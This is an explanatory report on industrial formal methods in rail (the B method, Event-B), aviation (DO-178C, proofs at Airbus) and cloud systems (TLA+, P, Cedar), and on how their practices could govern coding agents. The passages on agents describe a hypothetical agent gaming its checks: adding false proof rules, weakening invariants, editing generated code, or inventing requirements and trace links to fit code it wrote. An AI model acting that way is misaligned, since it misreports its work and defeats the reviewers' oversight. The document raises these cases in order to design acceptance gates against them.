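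Besides reading a model, people can check it with animation tools, which run it step by step to show what it does in a particular situation. Leuschel's *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* reports one engineer's experience that every model nobody had animated contained errors, even if it had been proved. One fully proved model of a parsing algorithm contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Leuschel's tool, ProB, found the contradiction when someone tried to animate the model.

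Leuschel's university and the company Thales took this further with a proposed European signalling standard called Hybrid Level 3. While working on a B model, they found more than 50 issues in various versions of the standard. In 2017, they ran the model itself in real time with trains on a test line in England. Railway experts who cannot read B could watch the model control a train and object if it did something strange.

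### Why a correct program can still be unsafe

In the block example, the proof covers the set *S* that the software calculates from the detectors' reports *D*. Safety also depends on *R*, the set of blocks that actually contain trains, and requires *R* ⊆ *S*. If a train stands over a failed detector, its block belongs to *R* but may be missing from *D* and *S*. The next train may then run into it even though the program meets its specification.

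Abrial extended B into Event-B to reason about the software together with its surroundings. Event-B describes a system as a set of states and the events that change them (Hoang, 2020, *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*). An event can be a calculation, a train rolling forward or a driver pressing a button. The model includes the assumptions about detectors, brakes and people, and the proof shows whether they are sufficient.

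A zone controller is a trackside computer that helps keep trains apart by working out how far each may safely travel. Alstom had developed the software for its zone controller in B, so the software conformed to its specification. But ter Beek and colleagues explain that this did not establish that the specified algorithms would keep trains safe. In 2018, Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf built an Event-B model that connected the real positions of trains with the protected zones that the software calculates around them. They could then prove safety properties about the trains, which engineers can use to check whether a later change to the algorithms is safe.

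RATP had a similar concern about Octys, a radio-based train-control system whose parts come from several suppliers. Bonvoisin explains that experts had agreed some of its safety constraints without documenting the reasons, partly because the suppliers were protecting trade secrets. A supplier on a future project might misread such a constraint. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Deharbe and colleagues, 2023) describes the Event-B analysis that followed. The analysts wrote an informal argument for each safety property, then formalised it. According to ter Beek and colleagues, this step often exposed gaps and unstated assumptions before the analysts had proved anything.

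The size of a model affects whether people can check it. Lecomte and colleagues found that a single model of a whole signalling system became long and complex but still lacked the detail needed to determine whether the system was safe. For a New York subway line, CLEARSY instead wrote separate models, each one or two pages long and readable by a non-expert. Each model sets out one part of the argument that the system is safe. These models are closer to the short, readable statement that people hope to check instead of agent-written code.

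### Correct software with the wrong data

Suppliers reuse the same signalling software on many lines and adapt it with configuration data, such as signal positions, gradients and speed limits. A proof of the software usually assumes that this data has certain properties. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues) describes Siemens software for the San Juan metro that had a complete B proof, but the proof's assumptions about the track layout needed a separate check.

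Errors in a signalling system's configuration data can be dangerous. In December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The signalling system had displayed a limit of 170 km/h. Investigators traced the incorrect display to an error in the configuration data that verification had missed.

People used to check such data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that comparing 100,000 constantly changing items with 1,000 rules usually took more than six months. Engineers now write the rules in the language of B, and a tool checks all the data in minutes, although writing the rules takes extra time. One rule requires every signal in the area of an interlocking, the system that controls signals and points, to appear in that interlocking's list of signals, and the tool reports any that are missing.

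In an early test, Siemens gave ProB data containing three deliberate errors. ProB found all three, plus a real error that manual review had missed. This is a single case, but it compares ProB with human review more directly than anything in the line 14 record, because both methods examined the same data.

The rules are specifications too, and they can be wrong. Most fit on a page, but some take up to ten. Independent engineers read each rule and test it with faulty data to check that it reports every kind of error it should. These tests can show that an existing rule is too weak, but not that a rule is missing.

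### Why B mostly stayed in rail

*Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes the B method's early concentration in rail to the difficult experience with SACEM and to large investments by RATP, the national railway and a public research institute. RATP could also require suppliers to use the method, and few other industries had such a determined customer. European standards strongly recommended formal methods for the most safety-critical railway software.

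Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of attempts that industry adopts a formal method only if a standard requires it, a customer requires it, or it speeds up a process about tenfold. The customer required it for Line 14, and data validation provided the speedup. Data validation also spread more easily than classical B because a company can add it at the end without changing how it develops software. Classical B replaces much of the usual development process, including most unit and integration testing, and needs a special code generator for each type of hardware.

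The method also requires people who can think abstractly. Lecomte cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's claim that only a third of the population can do this, and reports roughly the same proportion in the company's courses. The course figure is a trainer's impression, not a measurement, but the same difficulty arose in a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, where engineers had to specify a circuit dozens of times at different levels of detail. The circuit passed its product tests, but few people adopted the approach, partly because it needed CLEARSY's best people.

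B did not suit every rail task. RATP tried modelling the principles of interlockings in B, but found the language too different from what signalling engineers knew, and none of its suppliers used B for such systems. It chose model checking instead. Formal methods probably look more successful in the published record than they were. Ter Beek and colleagues suspect that some railway projects using formal methods substantially failed, but know of no written account of one.

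### From railway engineers to coding agents

Railway software is unusually well suited to proof. A typical train-protection program runs one main function that repeatedly reads its inputs and calculates its outputs. The programs supported on CLEARSY's platform have no operating system, no parallel tasks and no interrupts that change their data, and they use only whole numbers, true-or-false values and arrays of these. The Roissy engineers likewise considered their process suitable for logical software without floating-point numbers, the usual computer representation of fractions. Much of what coding agents write is different, such as web services that handle many users at once and rely on other companies' software. An agent could still use B's approach for a small central part, such as the rule that decides who may withdraw money.

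The requirements were also stable. Leuschel reports that line 14's software was still at version 1.0 more than two decades after the line opened. When software changes so rarely, it makes sense to spend months comparing a model with its requirements. A team that changes its product every week would have to repeat part of that comparison each time.

Agents could take over much of the refinement and proof. The line 14 engineers had to guide about 2,250 proofs by hand. An agent can attempt such proofs without adding risk if a trustworthy prover checks the result. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that a language model can likewise suggest an invariant for an interlocking without enlarging the trusted base, because the formal tool still has to validate it.

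They also suggest that language models could translate natural-language requirements into formal ones, which is riskier. A prover can show that a translated requirement contradicts another, but not that it omits something the railway's engineers meant. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that people tend to trust convincing output from language models even when it contains errors, and they want railway experts to validate it independently. On line 14, this validation by experts was the most important step even though people had written the model.

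The controls on line 14 also relied on cooperation. An engineer had little to gain from adding a false proof rule, since a colleague would check it and a train would depend on it. An agent tasked with getting a proof accepted may find that the easiest way to finish is to add a false rule, weaken an invariant or make a small edit to the generated code. A team can keep the railway's separation of roles by letting the agent change refinements and proofs but denying it write access to the abstract model, the proof rules and the generated code. The acceptance gate should then regenerate the code from the model and rerun every proof, without relying on the agent's report that they passed.

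## Aerospace: traceable requirements and independent checking

Line 14 had separate teams for development and validation because its builders and their customer wanted them. In civil aviation, regulators demand a similar separation before they approve the most critical software. They judge that software largely by the manufacturer's evidence, which has to show that the code does what its requirements call for and nothing else, and that someone other than the author checked this.

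The rules for this evidence are in DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It sets objectives and leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer. The European regulator, EASA, accepts the standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and asks applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

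Its predecessor, DO-178B, dates from 1992. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), nobody had since attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. The record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong. Projects can also spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

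### One requirement, from aircraft to test

*Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, gives a real example from Airbus of the lower levels of this process. A hardware unit copies data into memory while the processor does other work, and a small function reports whether the copy has finished. The first two steps below are invented to complete the chain.

1. *System requirement.* The cockpit display must not show data that arrived incomplete.
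2. *High-level requirement.* The software uses a block of data only after its transfer has finished without error.
3. *Low-level requirement.* The function reads the hardware's status register exactly once. If the busy bit is set, it returns BUSY. If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, it returns ERROR. Otherwise it returns OK.
4. *Source code.* In simplified form, the C function is:

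```
status = channel->SR;               // the only read of the register
if (status & BUSY_BIT)  return BUSY;
if (status & ERROR_BIT) return ERROR;
return OK;
```

5. *Tests.* Two bits have four combinations. Both combinations with the busy bit set must give BUSY, and the other two must give ERROR and OK. Each test also counts the reads, because the hardware may change the register between one read and the next.

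Engineers record links between neighbouring steps, then follow them down to find requirements that have no code or no test, and up to find code that has no corresponding requirement. Suppose a programmer adds a line that clears the error bit after reading it. All four return values are still correct, but another part of the program may now miss the error. No requirement covers clearing the bit, so the line can't be linked to one.

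The tests have to come from step 3, never from step 4. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that the revised standard makes this explicit, and that only requirements-based tests count when engineers measure how much of the code the tests ran. This rules out taking expected results from existing code, which agents tend to do.

That measurement is called structural coverage analysis. Code that no test ran may point to a missing test, an inadequate requirement or code that should not be there. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a decision of the form "A and B", three of the four true/false combinations are enough. The extra line that clears the error bit would pass this analysis because the test for ERROR runs it, so only the missing link to a requirement reveals the problem.

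### Levels and independence

A safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect of its failure. The level determines how many objectives apply and how many of them require independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* defines independence as verification of an item by someone who did not produce it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Requiring independence (Ansys) | Requiring independence (Rapita) |
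|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | Major: smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Its figures are exactly three higher at levels A to D, so the two companies probably count the same three objectives differently. On either count, the number of objectives that require independent checking falls much faster below level A than the total does. Level C has nearly as many objectives as level A, but authors may check their own work for most of them.

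### When a proof can replace a test

DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. Structural coverage doesn't apply to a proof, since no code runs. Moy and Ledinot describe four activities that take its place.

First, engineers show that every requirement has a proof, and that they know, understand and can justify every assumption the proof relies on. For example, a proof about a braking calculation might assume that a sensor never reports a speed above a certain limit, and someone has to show that this is true of the real sensor.

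Second, they check that the requirements are complete. For the transfer function, let *B* mean that the busy bit is set and *E* that the error bit is set. The contract's three cases are *B*, ¬*B* ∧ *E*, and ¬*B* ∧ ¬*E*. Exactly one of them holds for any register value, so the contract specifies one result for every input. A tool can check this, but the check would also succeed if someone had swapped BUSY and OK. No tool can detect a whole requirement that everybody forgot.

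Third, they show that outputs depend only on the inputs that the design allows. Fourth, they look for code that cannot be traced to a requirement. If the contract specifies all of a function's effects and the proof succeeds, code that can run cannot have any other effects. In the Airbus example, the contract permits a single access to the register, so a line that writes to it would make the proof fail. Unreachable code has no effects for a proof to examine, so DO-333 requires a search for it by people or other non-formal means.

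A proof about C code also has to hold for the compiled binary that runs on the aircraft. Engineers can check how the compiler translated the source, or use a compiler proved to preserve the source's meaning. Airbus has been moving to one such compiler, CompCert. CompCert also optimises the code, and *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12% improvement in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software.

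Manufacturers also have to qualify tools such as code generators and verifiers, meaning that they show each tool is fit for its particular use. A code generator can put a mistake into the aircraft, while a verifier can only miss one, but if the verifier's result has replaced a test, there may be nothing left to catch the mistake. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that qualifying a verifier means running representative cases and comparing the results with the expected ones. The detailed rules are in a separate document, DO-330, which Pothon says the committee kept independent of aviation so that carmakers or medical companies could use it as well.

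Qualification is modest evidence because it tests the tool on a limited number of cases. It also applies only to a particular set-up. *Formalise to automate* describes how the combinations of options, processors and operating systems multiplied until Airbus built a system that automatically reruns the qualification tests whenever a tool is used with a new combination.

### Airbus: proving one function at a time

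Since 2002, Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. In what it calls unit proof, an engineer writes a contract for each C function during design, a programmer writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets its contract. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra analysis of the compiled code, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change.

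Static analysers check whole programs for other risks without needing a contract for each function. Astrée, for example, can prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads past the end of an array. It had handled programs of 500,000 lines by the time Souyris and colleagues wrote. Its results also support the unit proofs, which assume that such errors do not occur.

Unit proof can miss errors in how functions work together. While proving one function, the tool replaces every function it calls with a stand-in. If a programmer misunderstands what a called function is for, both functions can satisfy their contracts and still do the wrong thing together. Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so engineers still tested the assembled software against them.

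For a decade the savings stayed small, partly because people prepared the inputs to the proof tools by hand. Verification had reached about 70% of development costs. Airbus then designed a new process in which compilers turn formal designs into code templates, proof inputs and tests. The goal was to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. On the first two projects, engineers could prove about 90% of the code, and about 90% of those proofs ran automatically once someone had supplied the loop invariants. *Formalise to automate* reports that the process had not reached the 75% target and gives an expected reduction of 50%, without firm measurements yet.

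A later paper, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020), reports results after two years of use. It covers three new products and about 60 developers, each of whom first took a 12-day course. Of 3,315 C functions, 98.5% had a unit proof and the rest had tests. Only 336 needed hand-written loop invariants, and 75 needed a person's help to finish a proof. The projects kept to their schedules, and Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house.

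These figures show that ordinary engineering teams can prove nearly all the functions in an avionics program. They do not measure how many defects the proofs prevented, and Airbus was assessing its own process. According to the same account, developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract, which can give the contract the same weakness as tests that agents derive from existing code. The proposed remedies are stricter process checks and better checklists for reviewers.

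### Dassault: savings that come with repetition

Dassault Aviation has experimented since 2004 with proofs about the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. A tool generates the C code from a graphical model, in units of about 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Most of them limit the range of a number.

Dassault had found that tests meant to break these assertions were costly and inconclusive. Control engineers instead argued by hand that no input could break them, which took about a person-month per model release. Proof tools now do most of this work. One tool calculates the possible range of each number and settles about 85% of the assertions, and automatic provers handle the rest.

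Setting this up also takes about a person-month and requires experts in both the model and the analysis, so the first release saves no effort. After that, a group independent of the model's developers can rerun the analysis without help, saving roughly a person-month per release until the algorithms change substantially. These savings are relative to analysis by hand, so they provide little evidence about how much effort proof takes compared with testing.

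### Ariane 501: correct for a different rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Rockets do not need approval under civil aviation rules, but the inquiry board's report shows how an unjustified assumption can lead to such a failure.

The fault was in the computer that measured the rocket's motion, which ran software from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large to fit, and the computer reported an error and shut down. The backup computer, running the same software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke apart.

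The unprotected conversion was the closest thing to a coding error, but it was deliberate. The engineers had protected four of seven similar values and left three unprotected to save processor time, because they believed those three would stay within range, as they did on Ariane 4.

The errors in the requirements were more serious. The specification for the unit did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. The routine had no purpose after Ariane 5 lifted off, and kept running only because Ariane 4 had once needed it. The specification also required the unit to shut down after any such error, because the designers had expected random hardware faults, for which switching to the backup is sensible.

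A proof that the conversion could never overflow would have succeeded if it had assumed Ariane 4's speeds. DO-333 requires someone to justify every assumption to prevent this kind of mistake, but that works only if the person checks whether the assumption holds for Ariane 5.

### The 737 MAX: a requirement that trusted one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle as required at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

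On the first aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so it acted on the false reading. It moved the tail surface as Boeing had intended for that reading, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. The final report by Indonesia's accident investigators treats this as a problem of design and of the assumptions behind it.

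The mistakes were in Boeing's requirements and assumptions. MCAS relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly and could move the tail surface much further than in an earlier version of the design. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and respond correctly, so it rated the failure as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Because of that rating, MCAS did not have to undergo some of the more demanding safety analyses. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of the pilots' response had not reproduced a false sensor reading or the other alarms it sets off.

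Tracing every line of MCAS code to a requirement, and having an independent checker confirm that the two matched, would not have exposed any of this. As with Alstom's zone controller, the missing argument was about the whole system, including its sensors and the people operating it.

The investigation also found an implementation error. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every 737 MAX when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Lion Air had not bought that option, so an earlier crew could not report the alert and maintenance staff had one clue fewer. The investigators listed this among the contributing factors, so the clean record Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 would now need a qualification. Tracing and testing should catch this kind of error, for example by testing the alert on an aircraft without the option.

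### Applying the rules to coding agents

Neither EASA nor the US regulator, the FAA, appears to have issued rules specifically for airborne code written by AI. Much of their recent work concerns machine-learning components inside aviation systems. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that its approach is "human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented", and pointed to a proposed rule from 2025 on trustworthy AI. The objectives of DO-178C are the same whoever writes the code, so a level A program written by an agent would presumably have to satisfy the same 71 objectives as one written by a person.

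An agent that only writes code can be treated much like a compiler. Qualifying a compiler takes too much effort, so manufacturers rarely do it and check the output instead. An agent that reviews code in place of a person is harder to accommodate because it would be a verification tool. Testing on representative cases reveals less about a language model than about a conventional program, since the model's answer may change with the wording of the question.

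If one model writes the specification, the code and the tests in a single session, there has been no independent check. Giving the review to a second copy of the model formally meets the definition of independence, but both copies had the same training and may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. Ariane 501 carried two computers with identical software, so the second could not protect against an error they shared. A model from another company is a better checker to the extent that its mistakes differ, which a team can measure by planting errors and seeing which ones each model misses.

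Even with a verifier, someone still has to compare the contract with the requirement above it, and this is the best use of a reviewer who wrote neither. DO-178C's levels suggest a way to allocate a limited number of reviewers according to the harm a failure could cause, with many independent checks for code that could kill someone and almost none for code that could only cause inconvenience.

Agents should make tracing less laborious, since they can maintain thousands of links. Tracing also helps catch features that nobody requested, which agents often add, such as a retry after a failed payment. But an agent can just as easily write a plausible link from the addition to a requirement. The acceptance gate can test the link by removing the linked code and rerunning the requirement's tests and proofs. If they all still pass, either the code is unnecessary or the checks are too weak.

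An agent could also invent a requirement to fit code it has already written. Developers at Airbus sometimes wrote the code before the requirement, even after their training. DO-178C allows requirements that arise during development and have no higher-level parent, since designers often need them, but engineers must pass these to the people responsible for the safety assessment. For agents, the gate can apply a similar rule and block any new requirement until a person approves it. In the payment example, that person would have to consider whether a retry might charge the customer twice.

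## Cloud systems: models of designs and checks that code follows them

Cloud companies write formal specifications only for the parts of a design where a mistake would do the most damage, such as the rules that keep copies of a customer's data in agreement. They change their software too often to account for every requirement, the way aircraft manufacturers do for critical programs. Davis writes in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* that engineers at the database company specify "some of the scariest algorithms". Most of these specifications describe a design and not its code, so engineers must separately check that the code follows the design.

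### A lock with two clients

TLA+, a language developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a design as a set of states and the steps between them. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a file and must never use it at the same time. A lock on the file is either free or held. Each client checks that the lock is free, takes it, uses the file and then releases the lock. In TLA+, the design could look like this:

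```
Init == lock = "free" /\ client = [c \in {"A","B"} |-> "idle"]

Check(c)   == /\ client[c] = "idle"
              /\ lock = "free"
              /\ client' = [client EXCEPT ![c] = "saw free"]
              /\ lock' = lock

Take(c)    == /\ client[c] = "saw free"
              /\ client' = [client EXCEPT ![c] = "using"]
              /\ lock' = "held"

Release(c) == /\ client[c] = "using"
              /\ client' = [client EXCEPT ![c] = "idle"]
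              /\ lock' = "free"

Next == \E c \in {"A","B"} : Check(c) \/ Take(c) \/ Release(c)

Safe == ~(client["A"] = "using" /\ client["B"] = "using")
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not" and `\E` means "there is". *Init* describes the starting state, *Next* lists the possible steps, and *Safe* is the invariant.

TLC, a model checker for TLA+, searches outward from the starting state, one step at a time. Here it finds eight states that satisfy *Safe* and then a ninth that does not. It reports the steps that led there:

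| Step | Lock | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | free | idle | idle |
| A checks | free | saw free | idle |
| B checks | free | saw free | saw free |
| A takes | held | using | saw free |
| B takes | held | using | using |

B acted on an answer that was no longer true. The fix is to merge checking and taking into one step, which the real system must then carry out as an indivisible operation. The corrected model has only three reachable states, and *Safe* holds in all of them. This result covers every order of events for two clients, however long they run, but it doesn't cover three clients.

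The model becomes more useful when it includes failures. If A crashes while holding the lock, *Safe* still holds, but B waits forever. That violates a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, whereas a safety property such as *Safe* forbids something from ever happening. A designer might therefore let a held lock expire. TLC would then find a new failure in three steps: A takes the lock, the lock expires, and B takes it. A may only have paused, and may still be writing to the file. One solution is to number each grant of the lock and have the file server refuse any write whose number is lower than one it has already seen. The invariant then has to change to require that no write from an earlier holder follows one from a later holder.

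### Amazon's experience since 2011

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began using TLA+ in 2011. Their account, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), covers 10 large systems. One is DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Before using TLA+, its designer had tested the code with simulated network failures, run it for long periods under heavy load, and written informal proofs that exposed several bugs.

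The designer then learned TLA+ and specified the copying and recovery mechanisms in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. The designer was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it either, but nobody tested this belief.

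In another case from the same account, an algorithm contained a bug that several reviews had missed and that appeared only after months of testing. An engineer new to TLA+ spent two weeks learning the language and writing a specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps. A second fix passed. The engineer knew there was a bug to look for, which may have helped in choosing what to model, but the flaw in the first fix was a new discovery.

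The 2015 account reports that engineers at all levels got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks. Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggle to become productive with it. The first users were probably unusually keen. AWS now also uses P, a language for describing a design as state machines that send each other messages. The team behind S3, Amazon's file storage service, used P when it changed S3 so that a read straight after a write always returns the new data, and it removed several design bugs early. TLA+ remains in use, and AWS (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories.

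Models also let engineers try bolder designs. The Aurora database team used P and TLA+ to find a way to complete a distributed transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two, without giving up any safety property.

This approach can miss failures that occur even when every component follows its specification. For example, when a server slows down briefly, its clients may stop waiting and repeat their requests, which adds load and can slow the server further until the service is effectively unavailable. In the 2015 account, AWS engineers wrote that they knew of no feasible way to predict this with a model. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages, and AWS increasingly studies them with simulations, some of which reuse its TLA+ and P models.

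### A simple program beside the real one

Engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how they can know the code implements the checked design. The answer in the 2015 account is "we do not know". For example, the program could check a lock and take it in separate steps even though the model does both at once. A correct design still helps, because careful coding seldom fixes a flawed one.

One way to narrow this gap is to write a simple program that gives the right answers, called a reference model, and compare the real program with it. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues did this for ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks, in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). ShardStore's index, which records where each piece of data is, uses a complicated structure on disk, while its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in memory. The reference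 models total 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for ShardStore itself.

A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, cleaning up the disk, restarting and reading the value back. It applies each operation to both programs and compares the results. Crashes need a looser comparison, because ShardStore is allowed to lose a recent write that has not reached the disk, but not one that it has reported as safely stored. Other tools explore the orders in which the steps of concurrent tasks can interleave.

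These checks stopped 16 issues before they reached production. Five were errors in ordinary functions, five involved crashes and six involved simultaneous tasks. In one of those six, a background task wrote new index data to disk, but before it could record the location, a clean-up task found that nothing referred to the data and discarded it. The check caught this before code review. Two of the 16 issues were mistakes in the reference models.

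Two experts in formal methods worked on the checks for nine months, and a third joined them for three months. The checks and models together are about a fifth the size of ShardStore's own code. The checks missed a bug that a human reviewer caught. Someone had added a cache, a store of recently used data, and every test made it so large that the code for handling data missing from the cache hardly ever ran. When the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug.

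### Checking recorded runs against the model

A team that already has a TLA+ model can compare it with logs of what the program did. Suppose the log of the corrected lock, without expiry, shows A taking the lock and then B taking it, with no release in between. The model doesn't allow this sequence, so either the code or the model is wrong, or the log is incomplete. Logs are often incomplete, so the checker can try to fill in steps that the program does not record. If locks can expire and the log omits expiries, the checker can insert one between the two events, which makes the run legal. In general, a run passes when the model allows at least one behaviour that fits the log.

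*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two attempts at MongoDB to check code against a model. The first was to check runs of the database server against a highly abstract model of how it copies data, which proved impractical. Generating test cases from a model of another product, Realm Sync, was much more successful.

Microsoft made trace checking work for CCF, a framework for cloud applications that handle sensitive data. CCF's servers elect a leader, which decides the order of transactions, and no term of office may have two leaders. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this protocol with 13 variables and 17 kinds of step. The researchers added the trace check to the automatic tests that run as the code changes. They think MongoDB's difficulties arose partly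 because its engineers did not let the checker infer unrecorded details.

The work uncovered six serious bugs in the protocol, although CCF was already in production and had thousands of lines of tests. Exhaustive search found the first, which was in how CCF counted votes while the group of servers was changing. It counted them across the old and new groups combined, when it should have required a majority in each. If servers 4, 5 and 6 were replacing servers 1, 2 and 3, then servers 3, 4, 5 and 6, a majority of all six, could elect one leader while servers 1 and 2, a majority of the old group, elected another. Operators had always changed one server at a time, so the bug had done no harm.

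Another bug first appeared in the trace check as a small difference between the code and the model, and the engineers needed the model to find out that it was dangerous. The leader records how much of the transaction log each of the other servers has confirmed. When a server rejected an update, the model left this number unchanged, but in a recorded run the code lowered it. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code. Simulating the revised model then produced a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties, and a test built from that sequence confirmed that the code could wrongly treat transactions as final.

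In two other cases, the tests passed even though the code was faulty. An existing test triggered one of the bugs but passed because its assertions were too weak, whereas the trace check compared the run with the model at every recorded step. In the other case, the team merged a fix that had passed all the tests, but months later simulation showed that the fix itself violated a safety property.

Getting trace checking to work took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC. A later, simpler model of what CCF promises its clients took about one engineer-week. Howard and colleagues also report that people first noticed many of the bugs while reading the code closely to write the model or align it with the code. The close reading therefore accounts for some of the benefit, and this experience does not show how many bugs it would have found without TLA+.

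A trace check covers only runs that happened and values the program recorded. CCF's test logs include the length of each server's transaction log but not its contents, so the check could miss an error that stores the wrong transaction without changing the length. AWS's PObserve tool extends the approach to live services by comparing their logs with a P specification.

### Proving a small critical part

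Brooker and Desai consider proof worth the effort at critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may do what. Cedar, an AWS language for access rules, is one example. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved properties of the model, such as that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules, and tested the production code against it with millions of random inputs.

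The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. The corresponding Rust production code has about 15,700 lines, including some parts that the model leaves out. The team chose not to prove the Rust code directly because it thought that the tools available then, including Verus (PDD Kit's verifier), were too limited.

Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs, all in the checker that looks for errors in rules before anyone uses them. One made the checker run forever on inputs so rare that random testing had missed them. Random testing found 21 other bugs, 10 by comparing the code with the model and 11 by checking general properties of the code. One of the 10 was an error in the model, which rejected a valid network address. In another, the model and the code measured the length of a text differently, because one character can take up several bytes. The team dropped the length feature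 because they decided it would confuse users.

Cedar's test generator produced only well-formed rules, so the tests missed crashes on some badly formed ones. Other bugs went undetected because they were in functions that had no tests of this kind.

Amazon formally verified the production program itself for the engine that authorizes requests across AWS, about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes the four-year project to replace the old Java engine with one that behaves identically. The team wrote a specification and an efficient program in Dafny, proved that the two agree, and translated the program into Java with a compiler they designed to produce readable code. The program is 2,751 lines long, and its specification and proofs take 11,570 lines. The new engine went into service in 2024 without incident and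 was three times as fast as the old one.

This project used testing and code review as well as proof. The team proved 52 general statements about the specification, but these could not show that it matched the old engine in every detail. Early random tests exposed 13 differences. The team then ran both engines side by side on live requests and found seven more. In one case, the specification ignored milliseconds in dates to keep the proofs simple, but some decisions depended on them. In the final comparison, the engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> requests. People also reviewed the generated Java, which helped win the trust of the engineers who operated the old engine and did not know Dafny.

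This case is encouraging for agents that rewrite existing software, because running the old program gives the expected answer for any input. A new feature has no such reference, so someone has to notice that details like the milliseconds matter.

### Checks for code that changes every day

Agents can change code many times a day, and some of these checks are fast enough to run each time:

| System | Check | Time | Reported by |
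|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | One recorded run, against the model of what clients see | Under 1 second | Howard and colleagues |
| Cedar | All proofs about the model | About 3 minutes | Disselkoen and colleagues |
| Authorization engine | All proofs, on many machines | Under 10 minutes | Chakarov and colleagues |
| Cedar | Random tests, for each property | 6 hours a day | Disselkoen and colleagues |
| CCF | Exhaustive search that found the voting bug | 48 hours on 128 cores | Howard and colleagues |

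Both teams with slow checks also run a shorter version more often. Cedar's long runs save a small set of useful inputs, and developers rerun the code on these before merging a change. CCF replaces most exhaustive searches with random simulation for a fixed time. An agent may still merge several changes before a slow check fails, and later changes may build on the faulty one. A sensible acceptance gate would therefore run the fast checks before each merge and require the slow ones before each release.

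Proofs can also delay a release when nothing is wrong with the code. While Amazon was building the authorization engine, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team cut the fragile proof obligations from 41 to four, partly by writing out more of the reasoning. Agents could make such repairs, as with the hand-guided proofs on line 14.

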